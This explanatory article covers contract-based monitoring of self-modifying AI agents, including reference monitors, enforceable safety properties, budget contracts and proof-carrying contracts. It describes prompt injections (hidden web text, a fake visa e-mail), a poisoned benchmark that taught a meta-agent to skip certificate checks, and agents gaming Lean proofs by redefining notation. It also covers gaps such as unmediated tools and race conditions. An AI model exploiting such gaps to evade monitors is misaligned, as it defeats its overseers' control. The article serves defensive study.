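# Auditing AI agents that can rewrite themselves: what contract-based monitoring guarantees and where it fails

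## The agent, the auditor and the contract

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software, called the harness, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions and carries out the actions the model chooses. Such agents read files, send messages and make payments on behalf of people and companies. A self-modifying agent can also change whatever determines its own later behaviour, from a line in its instructions to the model's weights. Auditing one means checking from outside that it stays within agreed limits. Contract-based auditing sets out those limits in a contract, a machine-checkable statement of what the agent may do and under what assumptions.

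An audit can go out of date when an agent rewrites itself. If an agent passes its audit on Monday and rewrites part of its code overnight, on Tuesday the auditor holds a certificate for a program that is no longer running. How much the auditor still knows depends on what the audit examined. Findings about the old code may no longer hold, but a finding that every payment goes through a checkpoint the agent cannot alter may be as reliable as before. Most of the formal work on this question is in preprints from 2026, so the assumptions behind each theorem deserve as much attention as the theorem.

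An office agent working on a single project might have a contract that lets it read one project folder, write to two approved addresses and spend at most 2,000 euros. The agent may also rewrite its own code.

### What an agent can rewrite

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-improving agents by whether the change is to the model's parameters or to the harness around the model, which the paper calls the "scaffold" and which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses similar categories. An auditor needs slightly finer ones, because different kinds of change leave different evidence.

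Instructions and memory are the easiest parts of an agent to alter. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) presents a method for evolving the text a model works from through repeated generation, reflection and curation. Some agents also have a memory tool, like the one included in the *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests, that lets them create, update and delete files that persist between conversations. If the office agent notes on Monday that a supplier likes early payment, its spending may change on Tuesday even though nobody has changed the code.

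In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), skills evolve, and an agent then executes them to learn from practice runs and assemble its own context.

An agent can go further and edit the harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent built around a frozen model and let it modify its own code repository. Each of 80 iterations produced a new agent, which the system tested on coding tasks and archived if it compiled and could still edit code. In *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026), the agent revises its harness in the middle of a task, for instance by building a diagnostic tool while it investigates a service failure. An auditor who checked such an agent once a quarter would find a different program each time and miss many versions in between.

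Weights, the numbers a model learns during training, can change too. In SEAL, a 2025 system by Zweiger and colleagues, a language model writes its own training examples, and fine-tuning on them updates its weights. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more stable than scaffold changes, but harder to reverse.

Finally, an agent can build a successor. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which a "meta-agent" edits both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for making improvements. The paper also describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmark that steered those improvements. Some tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, so the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate verification. Later versions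 inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks unrelated to the poisoning. Further evolution on a clean benchmark did not fix them.

For an auditor, the main distinction is between changes to text and changes to weights. Instructions, memories, skills, tools and harness code are all text, so an auditor can compare two versions and read what changed. *Meta Context Engineering* counts this as an advantage of its approach, which stores experience in natural language "rather than opaque weights", and Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about code changes that developers can inspect. Comparing two sets of weights shows that the numbers changed but very little about what the changes mean. An auditor can therefore read the changes to a successor's harness, but not those made by training a new model.

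Legibility helps only if somebody reads the change, though, and the Hyperagents instruction was passed from version to version in readable form. Even reading a change may not reveal its effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new testing tool can help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another, because the effect depends on the model's training and the task. An auditor can see from a diff what changed in the office agent's code, but not what the agent will now do with the 2,000 euros.

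### What an auditor can judge

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an earlier theoretical paper, notes that all these modifications amount to a change in the agent's future policy, the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has seen. An auditor can therefore examine the modification, the policy, or the actions the policy produces.

An agent's effects are its actions that reach the outside world, such as a payment, a message or a changed file. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) builds its whole framework on them. In its example, a security firm hires out an agent to probe a client's websites, and hidden text on one page tells the agent to send its findings to an outside address. If the agent obeys, a monitor refuses the request because the address lies outside the permitted scope. The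 monitor's decision doesn't depend on why the agent made the request, only on the proposed effect, the effects so far and the contract.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model the check on a proposed rewrite as a function V(p, q) that takes the current agent p and a candidate replacement q and returns 1 to apply the update or 0 to reject it. A gate is a procedure that makes this decision before the rewrite takes effect, such as a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer. Gating is harder than monitoring because it requires predicting how q will behave, whereas the monitor checks a specific payment or message.

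The most ambitious audit would judge the agent's general disposition, meaning what it would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, treats an alignment property as a set of acceptable behaviours and looks for an algorithm that can decide whether any given program's behaviour belongs to the set. Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can determine about other programs, rules out such an algorithm for every non-trivial set.

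Judging an agent only by its effects is a sensible way to define compliance, but an auditor who does so learns little about what sort of agent it is. If the office agent tries fifty times a night to mail the project files to a stranger and the monitor stops it every time, the agent has still kept its contract. In the model of David and colleagues, the trace, which is the ordered record of effects, does not contain these attempts, because a denial adds nothing to it. An operator who wants to know about them must keep a separate log.

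Auditors also differ in when they act. A preventive check stops an action before it takes effect, while a later audit finds the violation in the records. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) argues that a contract needs both preventive and evidential parts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) supports prevention because an agent is not generally a legal person who must answer for a breach, and because compensation cannot undo every harm. For example, compensation cannot bring back a confidential file sent to the wrong address.

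Prevention does not remove the need for a record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an e-mail and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed something it should not have. Somebody must establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy and which component was responsible. The paper allows three verdicts on each rule: comply, violate and undecidable from the record. The third applies, for example, if the log of the office agent's payments omits the amounts, because an auditor then cannot tell whether the agent kept to its 2,000-euro limit.

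### Contract, trace and monitor

The framework of David and colleagues gives these terms exact meanings, and the office agent fits into it without much strain. An event is one attempted effect, with its class, its parameters, a time and the identity of the agent. A trace is a finite sequence of events. The contract fixes a scope of targets, the kinds of effect it allows and forbids, a budget for each resource, and a list of which data may go where. An event is admissible after a given trace if it passes five tests:

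- Its target is in scope.
- The contract allows this kind of effect.
- The contract does not also forbid it (a prohibition overrides a permission).
- For each resource, the cost of the event plus the cost of everything already in the trace stays within the budget.
- Every declared flow of data goes to a permitted destination.

A trace satisfies the contract if each event in it was admissible when it occurred. The monitor is the program that applies the tests to every proposed effect and then allows or blocks it.

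On Monday, for example, the office agent reads a file in the project folder, mails a summary to an approved address and pays a supplier 1,400 euros. The monitor allows all three actions. On Tuesday, after the overnight rewrite, the agent proposes a payment of 700 euros. The monitor blocks it because the two payments total 2,100 euros, which exceeds the budget of 2,000. A payment of 600 would have gone through and used up the budget. The monitor calculates the total from the trace rather than the agent's own records, so a new version that starts with empty records still has only 600 euros to spend. If the operator started a new trace for every version, the new one could spend the full 2,000. The rewrite itself doesn't appear in the trace, because changing the agent's own code is not an effect on the outside world, provided that the monitor is not part of that code.

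All of this depends on complete mediation, meaning that every effect the contract covers must pass through the monitor before it happens. David and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and say that their guarantee lapses for any tool that bypasses the monitor. If the project folder contains the company's card number and the agent has an unmonitored web browser, the budget test can't stop the agent from overspending. The monitor must also be placed where it can observe what the contract refers to. A monitor deep in the operating system may detect that the agent has opened an encrypted connection but not what the agent is ordering.

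A guarantee's trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. David and colleagues include the monitor, the points at which it intercepts effects, and the contract, and they explicitly exclude the language model. Ciliberto and colleagues also exclude the agent. They trust a small proof checker, the software that controls access to the tools, and the descriptions of what those tools do. Both guarantees hold even if the agent is malicious or hijacked, which is a strong result. The contract belongs in the trusted base because the monitor will enforce it even if it is mistaken. If someone types 20,000 instead of 2,000 in the contract, a proof of the guarantee will not reveal the error.

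Two further words describe the quality of a check. A check is sound if it never approves anything that violates the requirement, and complete if it never rejects anything that meets it. Moser and colleagues state both for gates, with improvement as the requirement. Their gate is sound if V(p, q) = 1 implies that q really scores higher than p, and complete if a higher score for q always implies V(p, q) = 1. Either is trivial to get alone. A gate that rejects every rewrite is sound, and one that waves everything through is complete. A monitor that stopped the office agent from making any single payment above 100 euros, and kept count of the total, would be sound for the 2,000-euro limit and incomplete, because it would turn away plenty of legitimate purchases. (Complete mediation uses the word in another sense: it concerns which effects reach the monitor, and a monitor that sees everything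 may still judge badly.)

Every clause in the office agent's contract is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up at some finite point in the trace. If the agent overspends, the trace up to and including the offending payment is enough to prove the breach, and nothing later can undo it. David and colleagues prove that their contracts have this form for finite traces, but do not claim the result for infinite ones.

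Computer scientists call a requirement that something eventually happens a liveness property. An example is "The agent will send the client a final report." A monitor can never establish that the agent has broken this requirement, because however long the trace has grown, the report might still come. If the report is due by noon on Friday, the monitor can detect a failure at that point. But a monitor that can only allow or block actions can't do much about it, because blocking actions won't produce a report. Ciliberto and colleagues partly address this problem by holding payment in escrow. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip and obtain a visa, with 300 euros in escrow. The system releases the money when the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, and refunds it if the visa is refused or 30 days run out. The agent's owner is paid only if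 the agent finishes the job, though nothing forces it to finish.

### Four views and three questions

Proposals for auditing a self-modifying agent differ mainly in where they put the check. David and colleagues enforce the contract on the agent's effects, so a rewrite does not matter as long as the agent can still affect the world only through the monitor. Ciliberto and colleagues require a machine-checkable proof before each action that the action preserves the contract in every case their model of the tools allows. Gates check the rewrite itself, and no new version runs until it has passed. Gumbau Mezquita argues in a single-author preprint that a certificate can cover one version at one instant, and that no general algorithm can extend it to the next version.

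Much of the disagreement is about whether the monitor can be protected from an agent that can edit the software around it, whether the trace contains enough to reveal every violation of the contract, and which version of the agent the contract binds after the agent has replaced itself.

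## Contracts enforced on what the agent does

An auditor can control the point where an agent's decisions become payments, messages and file changes, without examining its code or weights. A plan to overspend, for example, costs a company nothing until a payment leaves its account. This approach suits a self-modifying agent because the monitor and contract can stay exactly as they were when somebody checked them, however often the agent changes.

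Computer security arrived at this position more than fifty years ago, when the worry was users who could run any program they liked.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported what a panel of specialists thought this would require. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel had to assume that a malicious user might have a valid account and could write and run new programs. Approving the programs already on the machine would therefore have given little protection. An auditor faces much the same problem with an agent that can replace its own code.

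The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required it to be tamper-proof, always invoked (a condition now called complete mediation), and small enough to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time shows how a system could fail these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check whenever it did work on the program's behalf. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. The size requirement is also a good reason to keep a language model out of the trusted base, since nobody can analyse one completely. A program that adds up payments and compares the sum with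 2,000 can be very short.

Anderson had little faith in the alternative of hiring a team to attack the system and fixing whatever flaws it found. He argued that if the team failed to break in, the system's security was still unknown. The same objection applies to an auditor who attacks an agent with hostile prompts for a week and finds nothing, and it is stronger if the agent will have rewritten itself by the following week.

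### What a monitor can enforce by stopping things

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps one at a time and terminating the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor cannot tell what the program might do later or might have done instead. Schneider deliberately left out compilers and theorem provers, which examine a program's text to learn about all its possible runs. Because the monitor does not rely on the program's text, it can enforce the same rules after the text changes.

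Schneider derived three conditions that any rule must meet if a monitor of this kind is to enforce it:

- The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation of it breaks the rule too. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
- If a run breaks the rule, some finite opening part of it already does.

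Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. A ban on information flow fails the first condition because whether a secret has leaked into a public value depends partly on what that value would have been in other runs, and the monitor observes only one run.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a monitor can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Any breach occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by preventing the next step. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later added this distinction to the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, which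 separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can prevent the office agent's payments but can only observe the arrival of noon on Friday.

A monitor for a safety property may need very little memory. To enforce the rule "send no message after reading a file", Schneider uses an automaton with two states, one before any file has been read and one after. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program if it attempts to send one. For a spending limit, the state is a running total. The monitor must keep its state where the program cannot write to it.

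### The contract in exact form

David and colleagues apply this theory to AI agents. Their monitor refuses a single effect and lets the agent carry on, where Schneider's terminates the program, but Schneider had already noted that adding the option of notifying the program would not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. The contract itself is a tuple of eight parts:

C = ⟨S, E_allow, E_forbid, B, D, Res, cost, flows⟩

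The office agent's contract might fill them in like this:

| Part | What it fixes | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| S | Targets in scope | The project folder, two approved addresses, the company's payment service |
| E_allow | Permitted kinds of effect | Read a file, send a message, make a payment |
| E_forbid | Prohibited kinds of effect, which override permissions | Delete a file |
| Res | Resources to count | Euros |
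| B | Ceiling for each resource | 2,000 |
| cost | How much of a resource each effect uses | The amount of a payment, and zero for anything else |
| D | Which class of data may go to which destination | Project data to the two approved addresses |
| flows | The movements of data that an effect declares | "Project data to the client", for a message with the report attached |

Let e be a proposed effect and τ the trace so far, consisting of the events e₁ to eₙ. In this notation the five tests for an admissible effect, written together as Adm(e, τ, C), are:

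1. **Scope:** S is true of the target of e.
2. **Allowed:** E_allow is true of the kind and parameters of e.
3. **Not forbidden:** E_forbid is false of them.
4. **Budget:** for every resource r in Res, cost_r(e) + cost_r(e₁) + … + cost_r(eₙ) ≤ B(r).
5. **Disclosure:** for every pair (c, s) in flows(e), D permits data of class c to go to destination s.

Given an effect e and the trace τ, the monitor allows e if Adm(e, τ, C) holds, and otherwise denies it and gives a reason. An allowed effect becomes part of the trace. Because the monitor allows exactly the effects that the contract C admits, its check on a single effect is both sound and complete.

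The paper also applies the tests to a less tidy case, a contract for web testing. The agent may send only GET and HEAD requests, the two web methods meant for retrieving information, and only to subdomains of the client's site. In one example, the agent requests a page within scope, and the server redirects it to a similar-looking domain. The monitor allows the first request but denies the second because the new address is out of scope. It also denies a POST request that carries an attack to the client's login page, because the contract does not allow that method even though the page is in scope.

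Only the budget test uses the trace. The others use only the proposed effect and the contract, which keeps the monitor simple but limits what a contract can express directly. Some rules depend on the order of events, such as a rule that a refund needs prior approval, or Schneider's rule about messages and files. To enforce them in the framework of David and colleagues, the software that prepares events for the monitor would have to attach the relevant history to the event as a label. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, avoid this by writing contracts in a temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen before, after or until something else. Their system, ContrAgent, turns each contract into an automaton that checks the agent's tool calls.

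### Why a rewrite leaves the proof intact

Let P be a finite sequence of proposed effects, and let Run(P) be the trace that remains after the monitor drops every effect in P that it denies. David and colleagues prove that Run(P) satisfies C for every P.

The proof is by induction on the length of P. If the agent proposes nothing, the trace is empty and contains no violation. Now suppose the claim holds for a sequence P₀, which leaves the trace τ₀, and the agent proposes one more effect e. There are two cases:

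- The monitor denies e. The trace is still τ₀, which satisfies the contract by assumption.
- The monitor allows e. It does so only if Adm(e, τ₀, C) holds, so e is admissible after everything before it. The earlier events were admissible when they occurred, and adding e at the end does not change what came before them. The longer trace therefore satisfies the contract.

Each sequence follows from the one before it, so the claim holds for all of them.

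The proof is easy, since a filter that removes every violation leaves none. Most of the difficulty lies in building a system that matches the proof's assumptions. The proof's simplicity also makes it useful for self-modifying agents. No step depends on the agent's code, goals or competence, so a change to any of them cannot invalidate a step.

Suppose an agent proposes the sequence P₁, rewrites itself, and then proposes P₂. Together these form one finite sequence, which the theorem already covers, and the result would be the same if a person or a random generator had produced P₂. The theorem also covers an agent that studies the monitor's refusals and adjusts its later proposals, because its proposals still form a finite sequence. The argument requires the rewrite to leave the contract, the monitor and the accumulated trace unchanged. The paper's separate rules for changing architectures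 assume that each change preserves mediation.

The office agent starts a new project with an empty trace and a 2,000-euro budget. It makes two payments, rewrites the planner that decides what to buy, and then proposes two more payments.

| Proposal | Total if allowed | Decision | Total in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 900 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
| Pay 800 | 1,700 | Allow | 1,700 |
| *(The agent rewrites its planner)* | – | – | 1,700 |
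| Pay 400 | 2,100 | Deny | 1,700 |
| Pay 300 | 2,000 | Allow | 2,000 |

In the notation of the theorem, P is (900, 800, 400, 300) and Run(P) is (900, 800, 300). The new planner may have treated the budget as if it reset each week, or hidden text in an invoice may have misled it. The monitor performs the same addition in either case. Splitting the 400 euros into four payments of 100 would not get the full amount through, because the monitor would allow three and deny the fourth.

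Building a second agent to make the payments would not get around the budget either. Each event records which agent proposed it, but the budget test adds up all events in the trace, so a helper or successor that uses the same monitor draws on the same 2,000 euros. Once the total reaches 2,000, even a one-euro payment fails. A refund from a supplier would not free up any of the budget, because costs in this framework are whole numbers from zero upwards and the total can never fall.

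The formal monitor handles proposals one at a time, and an implementation must do the same. Suppose two helpers each propose to pay 300 euros at the same instant, when the total stands at 1,700. If the software checks both proposals before recording either, both pass and the company has spent 2,300. The software must therefore check each proposal and update the total in a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

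### Stricter contracts and combined contracts

A company may have a general spending policy and want tighter limits for one project. David and colleagues say that a contract C′ refines C if it is at least as strict in every respect. Its scope lies within that of C, it permits no additional kinds of effect or disclosure, it forbids everything that C forbids, and none of its budgets is higher than the corresponding budget in C. C′ must also count every resource that C counts, with the same cost and flows functions. They prove that any trace satisfying C′ also satisfies C.

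The budget clause illustrates the argument. If C′ has a ceiling of 1,500 euros and C has one of 2,000, any total within the lower ceiling is also within the higher one. This holds only if both contracts count the same expenses. If C′ counted only payments to suppliers and C counted train tickets as well, a total of 1,500 under C′ might be 2,300 under C.

The proof compares the two contracts one event at a time, against the same history, so its reasoning also applies when an operator tightens a contract partway through a run. The paper's formal model assumes a fixed contract and leaves updates to future work. Suppose the operator lowers the ceiling from 2,000 to 1,800 euros just after the office agent's rewrite, until somebody has looked at the new planner. With 1,700 already spent, the monitor would deny the payment of 300 and allow one of 100. Every payment that passes the tighter test would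 have passed the original one, so the whole trace still satisfies the 2,000-euro contract, which would not be assured if the operator had raised the ceiling.

Refinement preserves compliance but may reduce usefulness. Schneider makes the same point about safety properties in general, noting that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, and that the strictest rule permits no runs at all.

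Sometimes two parties, such as the company's finance department and its client, each bring a contract. David and colleagues define a composition of two contracts that keeps only the targets, effects and disclosures that both permit, forbids whatever either forbids, and takes the lower of the two budgets for each resource. The composition copies Res, cost and flows from the first contract alone, so they require the two contracts to be compatible, meaning that these three parts are identical in both. A trace that satisfies the composition then satisfies each contract separately, though they do not claim the converse.

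If contracts are incompatible, their composition can allow an action that breaches one of them. Suppose the finance department caps spending at 2,000 euros before tax and the client caps it at 1,900 euros including tax. The composition uses the lower cap, 1,900 euros, but counts spending before tax, as the finance department does. A purchase of 1,800 euros before tax therefore passes, even though 20 per cent tax brings it to 2,160 euros, which is over the client's limit.

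The parties can agree on one way of counting before they combine their contracts, or they can keep two monitors and let an effect through only if both allow it. Schneider shows that monitors used in tandem enforce all their rules. The combined rules could still leave the agent with nothing useful to do, for example if the finance department forbade payments to foreign companies and the client insisted on a foreign supplier. Xiao and colleagues test a collection of contracts for such conflicts before the agent starts work.

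### From the proof to a working system

A single check takes little computation if the monitor stores a running total for each resource. David and colleagues give the time as O(|Res| + m), where |Res| is the number of resources and m is the number of data flows that the effect declares. This time does not depend on the length of the trace. For the office agent's payments, the budget test is one addition and one comparison. An auditor who has only the stored trace must add up all the earlier resource use again for each event, which takes time proportional to |Res| · |τ| + m, where |τ| is the length of the trace.

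These figures exclude the time needed to turn a raw action into an event, for example by parsing a request, resolving a domain name or putting a file path into standard form. Xiao and colleagues found that a related monitor added 0.16 milliseconds to each tool call on a laptop. They compare this with 50 to 500 milliseconds for defences that use a trained classifier or a second language model.

The soundness, refinement and composition proofs also exist in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program checks every step of an argument. That makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely. But Lean checks the definitions and assumptions as David and colleagues wrote them down, and it has no access to the company's payment system. An operator who wants to apply the theorem must separately make sure of the following:

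- Every real effect that the contract covers produces a correct event.
- Mediation is complete, and a denied effect cannot happen anyway.
- The declared flows include every disclosure that the operator wants to control.

If the connecting software reports a payment of 900 euros as 90, the company overspends even though the proof is still valid. Anderson's panel made the same distinction in 1972, when it asked for a proof that the model was secure and a separate demonstration that the implementation matched it.

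Such gaps are easy to create. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) applied the measurements from *Bounded Loops*, their preprint about spending limits and completion checks in agent harnesses, to their own work. They found six cases of a limit that was written where it could be read but that nothing enforced, including one in the hypothesis of a proposition in the preprint itself.

David and colleagues report no trial of effectiveness. The nearest evidence comes from a preprint by Xiao and colleagues, who tested contract monitors on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The written procedure permitted some of the tasks and forbade others. Without any safeguard, the agent completed 91 per cent of the permitted tasks but refused only 32 per cent of the forbidden ones. With the contract monitor, it completed 90 per cent and refused 98 per cent. With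 the procedure in its instructions, it completed 64 per cent and refused 94 per cent. A second language model that judged each call also refused 98 per cent of the forbidden tasks, but it blocked so much else that the agent completed only 24 per cent of the permitted ones.

The researchers then replaced the agent's model with a weaker one and kept the same contracts. The refusal rate fell from 94 to 45 per cent when the procedure was in the instructions, but stayed at 98 per cent with the monitor. Swapping the model is a drastic rewrite, so this result supports the claim that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent. The support is limited because the experimenters made the swap, and no agent in the tests modified itself. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

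A further test used recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions in e-mails, calendar entries and search results. Across 22 language models, the attacks had succeeded 18.0 per cent of the time. The monitor, using contracts written without knowledge of the attacks, would have cut this to 5.3 per cent. This result somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because the contracts used the benchmark's reference answers to decide which targets were legitimate. Of the attacks that got through, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call. Some, for instance, only changed the agent's reply. In the other 18 per cent, the agent made a harmful call with legitimate values.

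### What the theorem does not promise

Writing a correct contract is hard. Schneider observes that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, and some of those may be buried deep in the system. In David and colleagues' example, the instruction to test "all subdomains" of a client's site leaves unclear whether the agent may test a subdomain that leads to another company's servers. The office agent's contract limits how much the agent may spend but not what it may buy, so buying 2,000 euros' worth of gift cards would satisfy it.

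A contract can also be too literal. Xiao and colleagues turned the written policies of another customer-service benchmark into contracts and checked recorded runs against them. Between 97 and 99 per cent of one model's successful runs broke a rule against addressing the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A monitor enforcing that rule would have interrupted nearly all of those successful runs, so whoever writes the contract has to decide whether the rule is worth enforcing.

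The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do useful work. An agent that proposes nothing keeps its contract, and one that has ruined its planner by rewriting itself may keep proposing inadmissible payments until somebody notices. Even sensible refusals can reduce task completion. In the healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90 to 83 per cent under the monitor because the agent didn't try again after being blocked, even though it was told why and was free to retry.

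A monitor still cannot guarantee that an agent fulfills a duty to act, such as sending the client a final report. Schneider describes a rule for a shop under which, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver. A monitor can enforce that rule by blocking everything else, but the seller can comply by doing nothing at all. ContrAgent similarly can require a particular tool call as the agent's next action, reject any other, and tell the agent what it still has to do. If the duty has no deadline, the monitor can only treat it as pending until the session ends and then record a failure, which is useful to an auditor but too late to help the client.

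Finally, a sequence of permitted effects can do harm if the monitor stops it partway. Suppose the office agent's payments of 900, 800 and 400 euros were instalments on one non-refundable booking. The monitor allows the first two and denies the third. Every event in the trace was admissible and the total is within the budget, but the company has lost 1,700 euros and has no booking. A rewrite between instalments makes this worse, because the new version may have no record of what the earlier payments were for.

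A contract can prevent this loss by charging the full price to the budget when the agent pays the first instalment. If the proposed payment declares the full price, the monitor would then deny the booking at the outset, since 2,100 exceeds 2,000. Other interruptions are harder to foresee. Xiao and colleagues point out that withholding a tool's result from the agent does not undo what the tool has already done. As a more modest precaution, Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside part of the agent's budget so that when the limit forces a stop, the agent can still leave a written note for whoever takes over.

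## Contracts that demand a proof before each action

The monitor that David and colleagues describe has to determine whether an effect is admissible, so their contracts contain only tests that a short program can evaluate. A cap on payments is easy to write as such a test, but a rule about consequences is harder. Suppose a company wants its cloud bill never to exceed 100 euros, and cloud jobs keep running up charges after the agent has started them. Someone then has to work out whether starting one more job could break the limit, and the reasoning may differ from one action to the next. With proof-carrying contracts, the agent does this reasoning and the monitor only checks the result.

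### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from work in the 1990s on running other people's programs. The owner of a computer receives machine code from a stranger and has to decide whether to run it. A digital signature shows who produced the code, but as Necula pointed out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), trusted people and the compilers they write can also make mistakes. He proposed that the stranger should send a proof along with the code:

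1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which might state what memory a program may read.
2. A fixed procedure turns the program and the policy into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the statement and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The recipient derives the same statement from the code that actually arrived and checks that the proof establishes it.
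5. If the check succeeds, the recipient can run the code any number of times without further checks.

Necula's main example is a hand-written routine that adds up the integers in a list. The producer states that at the start of every pass through the loop, one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. The proof shows that this is true on entry, that each pass preserves it, and that the routine ends with an integer. It does not show that the integer is the correct sum, because the policy does not require that.

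The producer may need a long time to find a proof, but the recipient only has to check each step. The recipient therefore needs to trust the checker and the policy, but not the producer. If someone alters the code in transit, the proof will normally no longer match the statement it must prove, and if it still does, the altered code is also safe.

Each of these proofs covers one version of a program, so an agent that rewrites itself would need a new proof after every change. The blog post *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests such proofs for code that self-improving agents share with each other. Ciliberto and colleagues instead attach a proof to each action.

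### How a call gets through

The agent runs in a sandbox inside their monitor, the Airlock, and can reach the world only through the tools that the contract lists. The contract also defines a state, which is a set of records such as money committed and documents sent. The contract's clauses are conditions that the state must satisfy at every moment, and its goal is the condition for payment. Each tool comes with a model, a description of every state that could arise while the tool runs.

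A single call goes through these steps:

1. The Airlock publishes the part of the state that the agent may see.
2. The agent chooses a tool and an input, and submits them with a proof.
3. The Airlock works out what the proof has to establish, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation.
4. A small program checks the proof against the obligation.
5. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call once and records the result. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets the reason and may try again.
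6. Between calls, the Airlock runs a control routine of its own, which can wait, correct the state or close the contract.

Finding a proof takes time, and prices or bookings may change meanwhile. Each request therefore sets a maximum number of runs of the control routine, and the proof must cover all the changes that could happen during those runs. If the request exceeds that limit, it expires.

The Airlock has to write the obligation itself because an agent that could write its own would choose an easy one. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited changes of notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs. By redefining notation, a submission can turn a hard statement into a trivial one that looks the same. Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, a tool that compares submitted Lean proofs with a given specification, guards against this and against extra axioms.

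The obligation has an exact form. Let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in state s, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that the tool's model allows state s′ to arise during a call with input i that begins in s. The call is admissible in s if two conditions hold:

- D(i, s, s′) is true of at least one state s′.
- C(s′) holds for every s′ of which D(i, s, s′) is true.

If the requirement for at least one state were dropped, a call that the model did not cover would pass automatically, since there would be no outcome to check. The agent may know only a view v of the state, so the proof must show that the call is admissible in every state s that has the view v, belongs to an active contract and satisfies C(s).

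### The travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues use the example of a family's contract with a travel agency throughout. The contract covers a three-night trip and a visa, and it has three clauses. Total commitments, including fees, must not exceed 2,000 euros. The passport may go only to the consulate. Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt that both sides accepted when they signed.

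The agent asks for a rating of Hotel Aurora and receives an 8. It then proposes to book the hotel for the first night at 900 euros. Later, an e-mail that claims to be from the visa office asks for the passport at an unfamiliar address, and the agent tries to send it there. Simple models of the two tools would allow these outcomes:

| Proposed call | Possible outcome | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Book Aurora for 900 euros | No booking | All hold |
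| | Booking made, 900 euros committed | All hold, since 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7 |
| Send the passport to the unfamiliar address | Nothing sent | All hold |
| | Some or all of the passport sent | The passport clause fails |

The agent's proof for the booking goes through the two outcomes one at a time. The agent can't see the passport's contents, so the proof must work whatever they are, but no clause depends on them. The checker accepts the proof, the Airlock makes the booking, and the total commitment rises to 900 euros.

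The obligation for the passport call is false because one possible outcome breaks a clause. A false statement has no proof, so the agent cannot make the call. The call fails only because of the address, and the Airlock does not detect that the e-mail is a fraud. The agent can't paste the passport into an ordinary message either, because the Airlock holds the document and never shows the agent its contents.

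Payment works the same way. A call to release the agency's 300-euro fee fails while the visa is pending and succeeds once the agent can prove that the bookings and the visa are in place. The family cannot veto the payment at that point. If the 30-day deadline approaches, the control routine starts the refund early enough to meet it. This guarantees that either payment or refund begins by the deadline, but not that the bank completes the transfer.

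### What a proof adds to a list of permissions

A fixed rule specifies in advance which actions are acceptable. Ciliberto and colleagues compare their contract with a rule that allows at most 600 euros for each of the three nights. That rule keeps the trip within 2,000 euros, but it also forbids spending 900 on the first night and 500 on each of the others, a total of 1,900. Under the proof requirement, the agent may choose any amounts, in any order, and change its plan after each result, provided it can justify the next step.

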